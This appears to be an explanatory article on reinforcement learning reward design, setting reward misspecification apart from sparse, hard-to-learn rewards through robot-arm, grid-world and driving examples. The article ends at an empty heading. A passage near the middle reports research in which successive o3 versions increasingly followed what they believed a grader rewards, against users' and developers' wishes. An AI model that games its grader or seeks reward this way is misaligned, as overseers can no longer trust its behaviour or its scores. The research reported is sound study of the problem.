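# Reward misspecification versus learnability: when a correct reward is still hard to optimise

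## What it means for a reward to be correct, and for it to be learnable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning when it is easier to judge a result than to write down the steps that lead to it, as with robot arms, board games and, more recently, large language models. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, and that function can fail in two ways. It may give its highest scores to behaviour that nobody wants, or it may give them to the right behaviour when the program has no practical way of finding it.

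Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses misspecified and sparse rewards under separate headings. A misspecified reward is one that an agent can maximise without doing what the user wanted, a result usually called reward hacking. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. A sparse reward may be entirely correct, but it is zero for almost every state and action, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches the goal. The two failures can look alike from outside because the agent does not do its job in either case, but they need different repairs, and a repair for one can cause the other.

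### How an agent learns from reward

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. Time runs in steps. At each step *t* the agent observes a state *s* (for a robot arm, perhaps its joint angles and a camera image), chooses an action *a* (motor commands) and receives a reward *r*, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability π(*a*|*s*) of each action in each state; nowadays it is usually a neural network. One attempt at the task from start to finish is an episode. Training aims to maximise the expected return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

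G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates that with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so an agent that reaches the reward sooner gets a higher return.

The discount factor γ can change which policies are best. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of five cells with a reward of 1 for entering the cell at one end. If γ is 1, an agent in the middle cell does as well by walking away from the goal as towards it, because it can always turn round later. If γ is 0, both moves are worth nothing, because the reward is more than one step away. If γ is 0.9, the move towards the goal is worth 0.9 and the move away 0.73, so only the short route is optimal. The reward function is the same in all three cases, so whether it is correct depends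 on the discount as well.

The agent does not know in advance which actions pay, so it has to explore, that is, to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A simple method is to act at random some small fraction of the time. Many current systems, including most of those that train language models, instead sample from a policy that already has some randomness in it and improve it by a policy gradient. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes and then adjusts the network's parameters θ in the direction

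E[ Σ_t G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

The policy-gradient update makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Implementations usually subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average return, so that actions that do better than the baseline become more likely and those that do worse become less likely.

If every episode in the batch returns zero, every term in the formula is zero and the policy does not change. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) explains that the agent then keeps acting at random under its current policy until it happens on a nonzero reward, which can take extremely long. Even when a long episode does return a nonzero reward, the algorithm cannot easily identify which steps led to it.

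### Two definitions and a cup

A reward is correct if every policy that maximises expected return under it is one the designers would accept. If an unwanted policy ties for the highest expected return, the reward is misspecified. This test is demanding, and experts often write rewards that fail it. But it concerns only the policies with the highest expected return, so a correct reward may still rank mediocre policies in an unhelpful order or give them all the same score.

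Learnability is whether a given algorithm, starting from a given policy and with a given budget of episodes and computing time, can reach a high return on the reward. Calling a reward "unlearnable" is therefore shorthand for saying that it can't be learned with a particular algorithm, starting policy and budget. In Devidze's approach to reward design, a teacher chooses a new reward at each round to maximise informativeness, a measure of how much the reward speeds up learning. This measure depends on the learner's current policy, so a reward that helps an agent learn a good deal at first may help it very little later on.

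Suppose a robot arm must put a cup on a shelf. The policy starts from random movements and can train for at most a few thousand episodes of fixed length. Each cell of the grid holds one reward the designer might write.

| | Learnable for this arm | Not learnable for this arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 1 at the end if the cup stands upright on the shelf and the gripper has let go, plus payments for progress in a form that leaves the best policies unchanged | 1 at the end if the cup stands upright on the shelf and the gripper has let go; 0 otherwise |
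| **Misspecified** | At every step, a payment for how close the gripper is to the cup | 1 at the end if the cup is higher than the shelf; 0 otherwise |

The gripper-distance reward gives useful feedback from the start of training, and every curve the designer plots will look good. But the policy that maximises this reward moves the gripper to the cup and stays there. The plain success reward has the right optimum, but an arm moving at random will almost never lift a cup, carry it, set it down and release it, so the returns are almost all zero.

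The height reward in the last cell is the most misleading. It is wrong because it gives full reward to an arm that simply holds the cup in the air. But an arm acting at random never lifts the cup, so the designer sees only zeros and reasonably concludes that the task is too hard to explore. If the designer then gives the arm a better starting policy, the arm learns to hold the cup in the air, which exposes a flaw that was already in the reward.

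The column placements in the grid apply only to this arm. If the policy has first learned from human demonstrations and already gets the cup onto the shelf once in ten attempts, the plain success reward moves into the learnable column, even though the reward itself is unchanged. A reward's row depends on whether it is correct, so it stays the same when the learner improves.

### Goal misgeneralisation

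A policy can also earn a high return on a correct reward and do the task properly throughout training, but then pursue something else in a new situation, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known case, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. In the cup example, suppose every shelf in training is white and every other surface is dark. The arm may learn to put cups on white things, and in a new kitchen it will then put the cup on the white hob.

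The cases differ in their reward records. Under a misspecified reward, the bad episode scores well. When a correct reward is hard to learn, scores are already low in training. The arm that leaves the cup on the hob rightly scored well in training, but would score zero in the new kitchen if anyone ran the reward function there. Rewriting the reward would not help, because it is already correct, but training in more varied kitchens might.

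Many algorithms train a value function, a network that predicts future return, alongside the policy. *Reward Function Design* points out that these agents generally judge a far-sighted plan by that prediction rather than by the true reward. Training brings the prediction closer to the true reward in familiar situations, but the two diverge in unfamiliar ones. A reward therefore has to be correct in all the situations the designers care about, including those absent from training, whereas a high training return is evidence only about the situations that training included.

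### What a reward is for

The definitions so far treat the reward as a statement of the goal. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote a widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, argue that a designer should use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, never how. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may find a way to take pieces and lose the game. Knowledge about how to win should go elsewhere, such as in the starting policy or the initial value estimates.

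On this view, a designer should change the reward only to make it correct, and should make it learnable by changing the rest of the system. This rule is simple and guards against many serious failures, but it offers little help to a designer whose correct reward has returned only zeros and who has no better algorithm available.

Barto also co-wrote the best-known statement of a different position, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). The paper starts from evolution, which selects only for reproductive success but has produced animals that enjoy food, play and novelty. It separates fitness, the measure by which a designer judges an agent, from the reward that drives the agent's learning. The optimal reward is the reward function that, when built into this particular agent, yields the highest expected fitness over its lifetime across a range of environments. The definition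 doesn't require the reward to resemble the fitness measure.

Their main experiment put a simple learning agent in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of them produced fitter agents than any reward based on fitness alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, 0.04 on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some other reward functions kept the agent thirsty far less often but made it less fit, because they rewarded not being thirsty so highly that the agent did not eat often enough. Changing only the size of the thirst term could therefore turn an aid to learning into a wrong goal.

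A footnote in the same paper isolates learnability better than the main result does. The simplest fitness-based reward, positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The paper's likely explanation is that the agent started with value estimates close to zero. If every unproductive step gives a small negative reward, the estimates for actions the agent has tried fall below zero, so it moves on to untried ones. Without negative rewards, it loses this incentive to explore. Yet in a task that never ends, subtracting a constant *c* from every reward lowers every policy's return by *c*/(1 − γ), so their order doesn't change. The original and shifted rewards therefore have the same optimal policies, but this learner, with these initial values, can learn much better from the shifted one.

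Later work kept the separation. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, distinguish an objective reward that evaluates behaviour from the reward a designer builds in to guide it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, link the benefit of making the two differ to the agent's limitations. Sutton and Barto ask one question about the reward, but for the cup the designer now has to ask two: whether the objective reward is correct, and whether the training reward leads this arm to do well by it. The training reward may do so even if its own optimum is wrong, because the arm will never reach that optimum. This freedom is temporary, since a stronger arm might reach it. The approach also requires a sound objective measure to search against, and the 2009 experiments relied on exhaustive search in a toy world, which would be infeasible on a real robot.

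Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the idea that a reward expresses a goal. The claim concerns policy-gradient methods like those described above, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and moving rubbish. A robot that later works out what the button does has no particular reason to press it, because nothing has reinforced button-pressing. Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy do not show that real agents will pursue reward, because the theorems assume more thorough exploration than any real-world agent could survive.

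If that is right, a reward's optimal policies are a poor guide to what training will produce, and the definition of correctness predicts less. The practical question is then which behaviours the reward strengthens among those the agent tries, which is close to the question of learnability. Misspecification still matters, because an arm that happens to hold the cup aloft under the height reward will do so more often afterwards, whatever it is "trying" to get, if anything. In a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner similarly explains that the original essay was about agents that value the reward signal for its own sake, not agents that find unintended solutions that happen to score well.

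The scope of the claim is disputed. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner has also come to think reward-seeking more likely since 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before their reinforcement learning begins. Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking in successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run without safety training. They gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, set these against the wishes of users or developers, and measured how far each copy's behaviour followed what it believed the grader rewarded. Later versions followed it more. The test does not distinguish valuing the grader's approval for itself from using it as a means to something else, so it does not refute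 Turner's central claim. But a policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader will search for the grader's mistakes rather than find them only by chance, and even a faultless grader does not ensure that the policy will behave well when nobody is grading.

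## Writing the reward and checking that it states the task

A designer can often check whether a reward is correct before training an agent, by computing the best policy for a simplified version of the task and seeing what it does. Because this policy is computed rather than learned, bad behaviour suggests a problem with the reward, not the learner.

1. Write down the true task metric, the measure of success that matters whether or not the agent trains on it.
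2. Turn the metric into a reward and choose a discount factor.
3. Build a version of the task small enough to list every state, and compute the optimal policy under the reward.
4. Score that policy on the true metric and compare it with the policy the designer intended.
5. Repeat the comparison on easy and hard layouts of the task.

### From a metric to a reward

For the cup, the metric could be the share of episodes that end with the cup upright on the shelf and the gripper open. This scores whole episodes and depends only on the outcome. Turning a metric into a reward is safest when the sum of the rewards has a plain meaning, as Knox recommends in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If an agent gets a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, its return is minus the time it took. If it gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, its expected return is its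 probability of winning. Knox contrasts these with a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal. The return is then the number of steps taken towards the goal, so without discounting an agent can keep increasing it by stepping back and forth and never arriving.

For tasks with several aims, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, list the objectives and ask why each one matters until only basic ones remain. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both come down to saving time. The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as trip duration, and sets the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of invented journeys. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. If an objective has no direct measure, Shi and Knox advise splitting it into more concrete parts. If the agent could game a measure, they advise adding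 others, so that it could satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the designer wants. Even so, their own example measures collisions by peak acceleration, which would also penalise an emergency stop that prevents a collision.

### Solving a small version exactly

Value iteration is a standard way to compute an optimal policy when the designer knows how the environment responds to each action. It keeps a number V(*s*) for every state, an estimate of the best return obtainable from there, and starts them all at zero. It then sweeps through the states repeatedly, replacing each estimate with

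V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where P(*s*′|*s*,*a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The update looks one step ahead and keeps the value of the best action. In the five-cell corridor described earlier, with a reward of 1 for entering the end cell and γ at 0.9, the first sweep gives the cell next to the end a value of 1, the second gives the middle cell 0.9, and the third gives the cell beyond it 0.81. The sweeps stop when no estimate changes by more than a small threshold. The optimal policy then takes, in each state, the action with the highest value.

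Value iteration can handle a sparse reward because each sweep covers every state, so it doesn't rely on an agent happening to reach the goal. A crude model of the cup task might record only where the cup is, whether the gripper is holding it and how many steps remain. With the reward for height, value iteration on this model would reveal the flaw, which stays hidden while an untrained arm scores only zeros. But the model can't expose faults in anything it leaves out. For example, if the cup can't tip over in the model, value iteration won't reveal that the reward fails to require an upright cup.

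### Thirty experts on a small grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, applied this check to rewards written by 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, more than half of them doctoral students. The task was Hungry Thirsty, adapted from the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues used in 2009. As before, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and the true metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. On each of its 200 steps, the agent can eat, drink or move in one of four directions, though walls block some moves. A meal removes hunger for one step, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step.

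A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst: *hungry and thirsty*, *hungry only*, *thirsty only*, and *neither*. The true metric is itself such a reward, with the values [0, 0, 1, 1] in that order.

Each participant had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the reward had to work wherever the food and water were. Booth and colleagues then ran value iteration for each layout, once with the participant's reward and discount factor and once with the true-metric reward, and tested the resulting policies for 100 episodes. A reward passed if its policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the true-metric policy did.

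With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. So 53% of the experts wrote a reward that failed to encode the task, and at least 11 of those 16 faulty rewards would have looked correct to anyone who checked only the easier layout. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the general reason: designers make sure that a reward works in the situations they think of, but agents then encounter others. The paper proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer considered.

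### Why an agent would drink for ever

Participant P25 submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], based on three comparisons that each sound sensible: having neither need is best, having both is worst, and being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger.

Suppose the agent stands at the water and drinks on every step. It is hungry but not thirsty, so it receives a reward of 0.3 per step. It could instead go for food, which may be nine steps away on the 4 × 4 grid in P25. If we ignore discounting and assume the agent does not get thirsty again on the way, the reward for an average trip is as follows.

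| Stage | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry only | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 10 | 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1.0 = −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

Drinking for the same 29 steps yields a total reward of 8.7. The trip was also lucky, because thirst returns before the agent reaches the food about 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). When that happens, the agent walks back at −1 per step without having eaten. The best policy under P25's reward is therefore to stay at the water and drink until the episode ends, hungry throughout. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the lucky trip would yield 10 and drinking would yield 0.

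Booth and colleagues traced mistakes of this kind to a habit of ranking states by how good they are and forgetting that the agent adds up rewards. In the interviews, 83% of participants ranked states this way, and only about 30% mentioned accumulation. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water. Yet P23's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

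Putting the states in the right order is not enough even in simpler tasks. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, took a grid with a goal, some lava and ordinary cells, and drew 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava lowest and the goal highest. For 90.5% of these rewards, the optimal policy was plainly inferior: some other policy did at least as well both at reaching the goal early and at staying out of the lava, and better at one of them. Zhou and colleagues prove that a simple rule prevents this when both lava and goal end the episode:

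r_lava < r_ordinary / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from wandering among ordinary cells forever. With γ at 0.9, rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary cell and 0 for the goal are in the right order, but wandering forever has a return of −9. An agent some way from the goal can then get a higher return by ending the episode in the lava.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

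A reward that passes the exact check may still be hard to learn from, and most designers deal with that by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The resulting reward may work only with the algorithm and settings used during the trials, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

To measure how much a reward's success depends on the learner, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, having excluded those that obviously favoured staying at the water. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the return to expect from each action in each state. Each reward got ten training runs of 2,000 episodes at each setting, and its score was the number of steps on which the agent was fed during training. The researchers then compared the rankings of rewards at different settings using Kendall's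 τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, τ ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. Between two learning rates, which set how far each experience shifts the estimates, it was 0.11, so here too a reward's rank at one setting barely predicted its rank at the other.

Many of those rewards may have been misspecified, and changing the discount can change which policies are optimal, so this experiment does not separate the two kinds of failure. A second comparison comes closer to isolating learnability. It used 107 rewards written by the study's participants that had passed the exact check in easy layouts. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each: Q-learning, its neural-network variant DDQN, and the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, τ was between −0.08 and 0.13. The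 sixth pair, A2C and PPO, agreed somewhat, with a τ of 0.25.

Noise explains part of the disagreement, because ten runs give only a rough average. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] at first scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Over 30 further runs, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still very large gap.

The participants' own choices showed the same pattern. Booth and colleagues assessed the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had dropped a reward that clearly outperformed their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition of overfitting is generous, because one algorithm is enough and the test doesn't use the settings the participant had chosen. Still, some of the gaps were large, as when P20 dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted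 one that scored 1,031.

All the available algorithms could learn from the plain true-metric reward, yet 97% of the participants added guidance to it. For PPO and A2C, the plain reward was the best of all 107 rewards. Booth and colleagues advise designers to define one reward that states the task and another that is treated as a setting of the learning algorithm, much like the objective and training rewards described earlier.

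### Checks for tasks too large to solve

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks that need no exact solution, so they can be used for tasks like driving on a city street, where nobody can list every state. The right-hand column applies them to the cup.

| What to look for | If found | Example with the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for behaviour rather than outcomes, with no guarantee that it is safe | Fault | Paying the gripper to be near the cup |
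| Two episodes that the reward and people rank differently | Fault | A smashed cup outscores an untouched one |
| Too much tolerance of risk | Fault | Trying pays even if half the cups break |
| Loopholes that trained policies exploit | Fault | Holding the cup in the air |
| Missing outcomes | Warning | Nothing about spilling the contents |
| The same outcome counted twice | Warning | Separate penalties for dropping and for breaking |
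| Tuning by trial and error | Warning | Changing weights until this arm learns |
| An incomplete description of the problem | Warning | No stated discount or episode length |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on autonomous driving. At least 13 of them rewarded behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, which usually but not always goes with good driving. The comparison of episodes used one drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and another in which the car stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car, but the crash earned more in seven of the nine papers that gave enough detail to calculate both returns. This mistake is easy to make, because a car that gets 1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for crashing finishes with 3, while the parked car finishes with 0.

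The other two rewards ranked these drives correctly but still made driving worthwhile at far too high a risk of crashing. Suppose a completed trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. If trips succeed with probability *p*, driving has an expected return of 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which is above zero whenever *p* exceeds 5/6. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked even if one trip in seven ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per collision. Even for the strictest of the nine rewards, the break-even crash rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

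One possible defence of these rewards is that a realistic crash penalty would teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. That concern is about learnability, and Knox and colleagues suggest remedies that don't change the task. The designer can start from a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of episodes into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some episodes, the designer ranks them again by their return under the reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

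σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ. For example, we can add a fourth policy to the three drives above that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest. Its expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. One of the six pairs is reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping, which adds guidance without changing the best policies, doesn't change the coefficient if all episodes start in the same way.

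In a test on Hungry Thirsty, 11 practitioners chose one reward from each pair, with 12 ranked episodes to help them. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when shown only the rewards, 93% when also given the coefficient, and 95% when a chart of the rankings was added. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the ranking came from the true metric, so the test did not include the work of producing a ranking or the errors a person might make in doing so.

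*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which eleven practitioners chose eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulation where a craft must touch down between two flags. Agents trained on the rewards of the six who saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other five. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

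The score is reliable only if the set of episodes behind it is large and varied enough. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that, in a racing simulator, the coefficient reliably predicted which rewards would produce preferred drivers only once the set of human preferences was large enough. And if no episode shows endless drinking, P25's reward may get a good score. A designer should therefore include examples of every cheat they can think of among the episodes to be ranked. Some automated reward-writing systems use a cruder form of the same check. For example, before training with a new reward, CARD tests whether that reward ranks past successes above past failures, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026).

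### When the metric is missing or no reward fits

All these checks compare the reward with something the designer already trusts. In Hungry Thirsty, that was a simple count of steps. A driving metric would have to weigh journey time, injuries, fuel, the law and the interests of people outside the car. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one such metric serves those people better than another.

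Even an established metric can be wrong. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched simulated humanoid robots that had learned to walk and crawl. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The team also wrote scripts that made the robots hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable scores. Two raters is a small sample, but the scripts are enough to prove that the metric is flawed. Somebody should therefore watch the optimal policy at step 4 as well as read its score.

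Some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward on single steps, however well the designer understands them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove this for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid may go in any direction as long as it always keeps to the same one. A simpler example has two states and two actions, and the agent should use a different action in each state. There are two ways to do this, and both can be optimal only if the two actions are equally good in each state. But then using the same action in both states is also optimal. For small, fully known environments, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

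The result is less limiting for a designer who would accept any one of the acceptable policies, because the proof requires all of them to be optimal. On the grid, that designer could reward moving left. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that any single policy that is fixed and not random can be expressed by some reward. But writing that reward may require already knowing the policy the agent was supposed to find. Adding memory to the state, such as the direction of the agent's first move, is often more practical.

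The limits are tighter if the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that single-step rewards cannot do this for most tasks that involve risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They also usually cannot express a requirement that the agent always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does so. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) discusses the aim of maximising the probability of never entering a bad state. A penalty for each visit measures the expected number of visits instead. Under that penalty, a policy with a 10% chance of one visit scores better than a policy with a 5% chance of a hundred visits, although the second is more likely to avoid the bad state altogether.

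Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. A designer who fixes a reward for one layout and then sees it fail on another may therefore be looking for a shared reward that does not exist. This does not explain the experts' mistakes in the Hungry Thirsty study, because [0, 0, 1, 1] states the task correctly in all twelve layouts.

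## Estimating whether the agent will ever find a sparse reward

An agent can learn nothing from a correct reward if it never reaches the rewarded outcome. Suppose a lock has four buttons and opens after ten presses in the right order, and the reward is 1 if it opens and 0 otherwise. This reward is correct because only a policy that enters the code gets the highest return. Value iteration would find the code in ten sweeps, but an agent that presses buttons at random succeeds with probability 4⁻¹⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 episodes. Until it first succeeds, it gets 0 for every attempt, even one that goes wrong only at the last press.

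### Why exact gradients do not help

More computing power might seem to be the answer. With enough episodes in each batch, the average update approaches the exact policy gradient, which is never quite zero. But it is extremely small. Suppose the whole policy depends on one parameter θ, and the probability of success is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected return is then p, and its gradient is

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

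If training moves θ at a rate equal to this gradient, the chain rule gives the growth of p:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

For small p this is close to p². Integrating dp/p² from a starting value p₀ to p gives a time of 1/p₀ − 1/p, so the policy needs about 1/p₀ units of time to escape the region of small p, where one unit is one update with a learning rate of 1. Starting from p₀ = 4⁻¹⁰, the policy takes about 1,048,600 updates to reach a success rate of one half, and it spends half of them going from one success in a million to two. It passes 1% about 110 updates before it reaches one half. A policy that starts at 10% needs about 13 updates.

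A more realistic policy would have separate parameters for each press. The same calculation then gives about 150,000 updates, and the number still rises nearly fourfold with each press added to the code.

Estimating the gradient from sampled episodes is no faster. θ doesn't change after a failure, because the return is 0, and it jumps by almost 1 after a success. The exact gradient is the average of about a million zeros and one such jump.

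Agarwal and colleagues (2019) prove a similar result in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* for a chain of H + 2 states, where the agent reaches the reward by repeatedly choosing one particular action out of four. The theorem assumes that the parameters are the action probabilities, that the right action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, and that the discount factor is H/(H + 1). The gradient is then at most (1/3)^(H/4), and for long chains the same bound applies to many of the higher derivatives that more elaborate optimisers use. When H is 600, the bound is about 10⁻⁷², even though the policy's return is at least 75 below the best possible. Adding a number that small to a parameter changes nothing in ordinary computer arithmetic. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) gives a more general version: if the rewards and the derivatives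 of log π are bounded, the gradient shrinks to zero along with the probability of receiving any reward.

The natural policy gradient can correct for a small gradient by dividing it by a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the policy, which in the one-parameter example is also p(1 − p). θ then rises at a constant rate, and p reaches one half after about 14 units of time instead of a million. But a batch without successes provides no gradient to rescale.

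### When the agent succeeds but cannot tell why

A sparse reward can therefore hold up learning in several ways, which variants of the lock can separate.

| Obstacle | A lock that shows it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never sees a success | Pays 1 only if all ten presses are right | About a million episodes of random play |
| The agent sees rewards but cannot tell which actions earned them | Pays after the tenth press, 1 for each press that was right | About 16 random episodes for each button at each position |
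| The gradient is too small or too noisy | Pays 1 only if all ten presses are right, but the learner has the exact gradient | With one parameter, about a million plain updates or 14 rescaled ones |

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned a reward. On the lock that rewards each right press, the agent receives nothing until the end, but random play still earns 2.5 on average. The right first press raises the return by 1, while luck with the other nine presses typically moves it up or down by about 1.3. Averaging 16 random episodes for each choice of first button reduces that noise to about 0.3, so the right button usually has the highest average. The delay does little harm here because the return still reflects partial success.

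Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, found the same contrast in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. An agent chooses a series of velocities and gets most of its reward for ending up at a target, so the reward is both rare and delayed. If the starting policy ends far from the target, the learning time is roughly proportional to

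e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the distance from the policy's average endpoint to the target. The unit of distance is the target's effective width, which combines its size with the spread of the agent's exploration. Starting six widths away instead of four makes learning take about 9,000 times as long. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but it does not grow with the number of steps in an episode. The delay only adds a later phase in which the agent, now able to reach the target, straightens its path.

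Delayed rewards are relatively easy to learn from in this model, because the agent picks all its velocities in advance and they add up. Delay can slow learning severely when the value of one action depends on what the agent does later. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a chain of states with at most three actions in each. Even though their learner begins with a uniform policy, starts episodes in every state and uses exact gradients, the time each main state takes to learn is at least on the order of the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the next three at two-place intervals take roughly 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The natural policy gradient avoids this growth. The chain is artificial, so it is little guide to how often real tasks are this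 hard, but it proves that reaching the reward often is not always enough to make learning fast.

### Worst cases and systematic exploration

No algorithm can escape a long search in every environment. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any algorithm, any number of actions A and any episode length T, there is an environment in which the algorithm needs at least

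T(⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1)

steps to have an even chance of finding the best policy. With four buttons and ten presses, that is about 5.2 million presses, or half a million episodes. The hard case is a lock that gives no sign of progress, so that the agent can only try one code after another.

Many tasks do give signs of progress. Suppose the lock clicks and resets at the first wrong press. The reward is unchanged, and random play still needs about a million episodes. But an agent that remembers which buttons caused a reset will fail at most 30 times, three times at each of the ten positions, before opening the lock.

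Strategic exploration algorithms apply this idea more generally. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes one called UCB-VI, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action in each state. The bonus is proportional to 1/√n after n tries, so the agent favours actions it has seldom tried. Over N episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, its total shortfall in return is at most about HS√(AN), ignoring logarithmic factors. Uniform random exploration, by contrast, needs on the order of 2^H episodes to open a lock with only two buttons. Agarwal and colleagues note that two older exploration algorithms, E³ and R-MAX, can solve their chain with polynomially many samples.

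These guarantees are useful only when the number of states is small. A robot with a camera rarely receives the same image twice, so counting visits to each state helps little. *PC-PG* (2020) instead calculates the bonus from features that similar states share, and combines it with a policy gradient. But the most common deep reinforcement learning algorithms still explore more or less at random, and worst-case bounds cannot explain why they often succeed anyway.

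### The effective horizon

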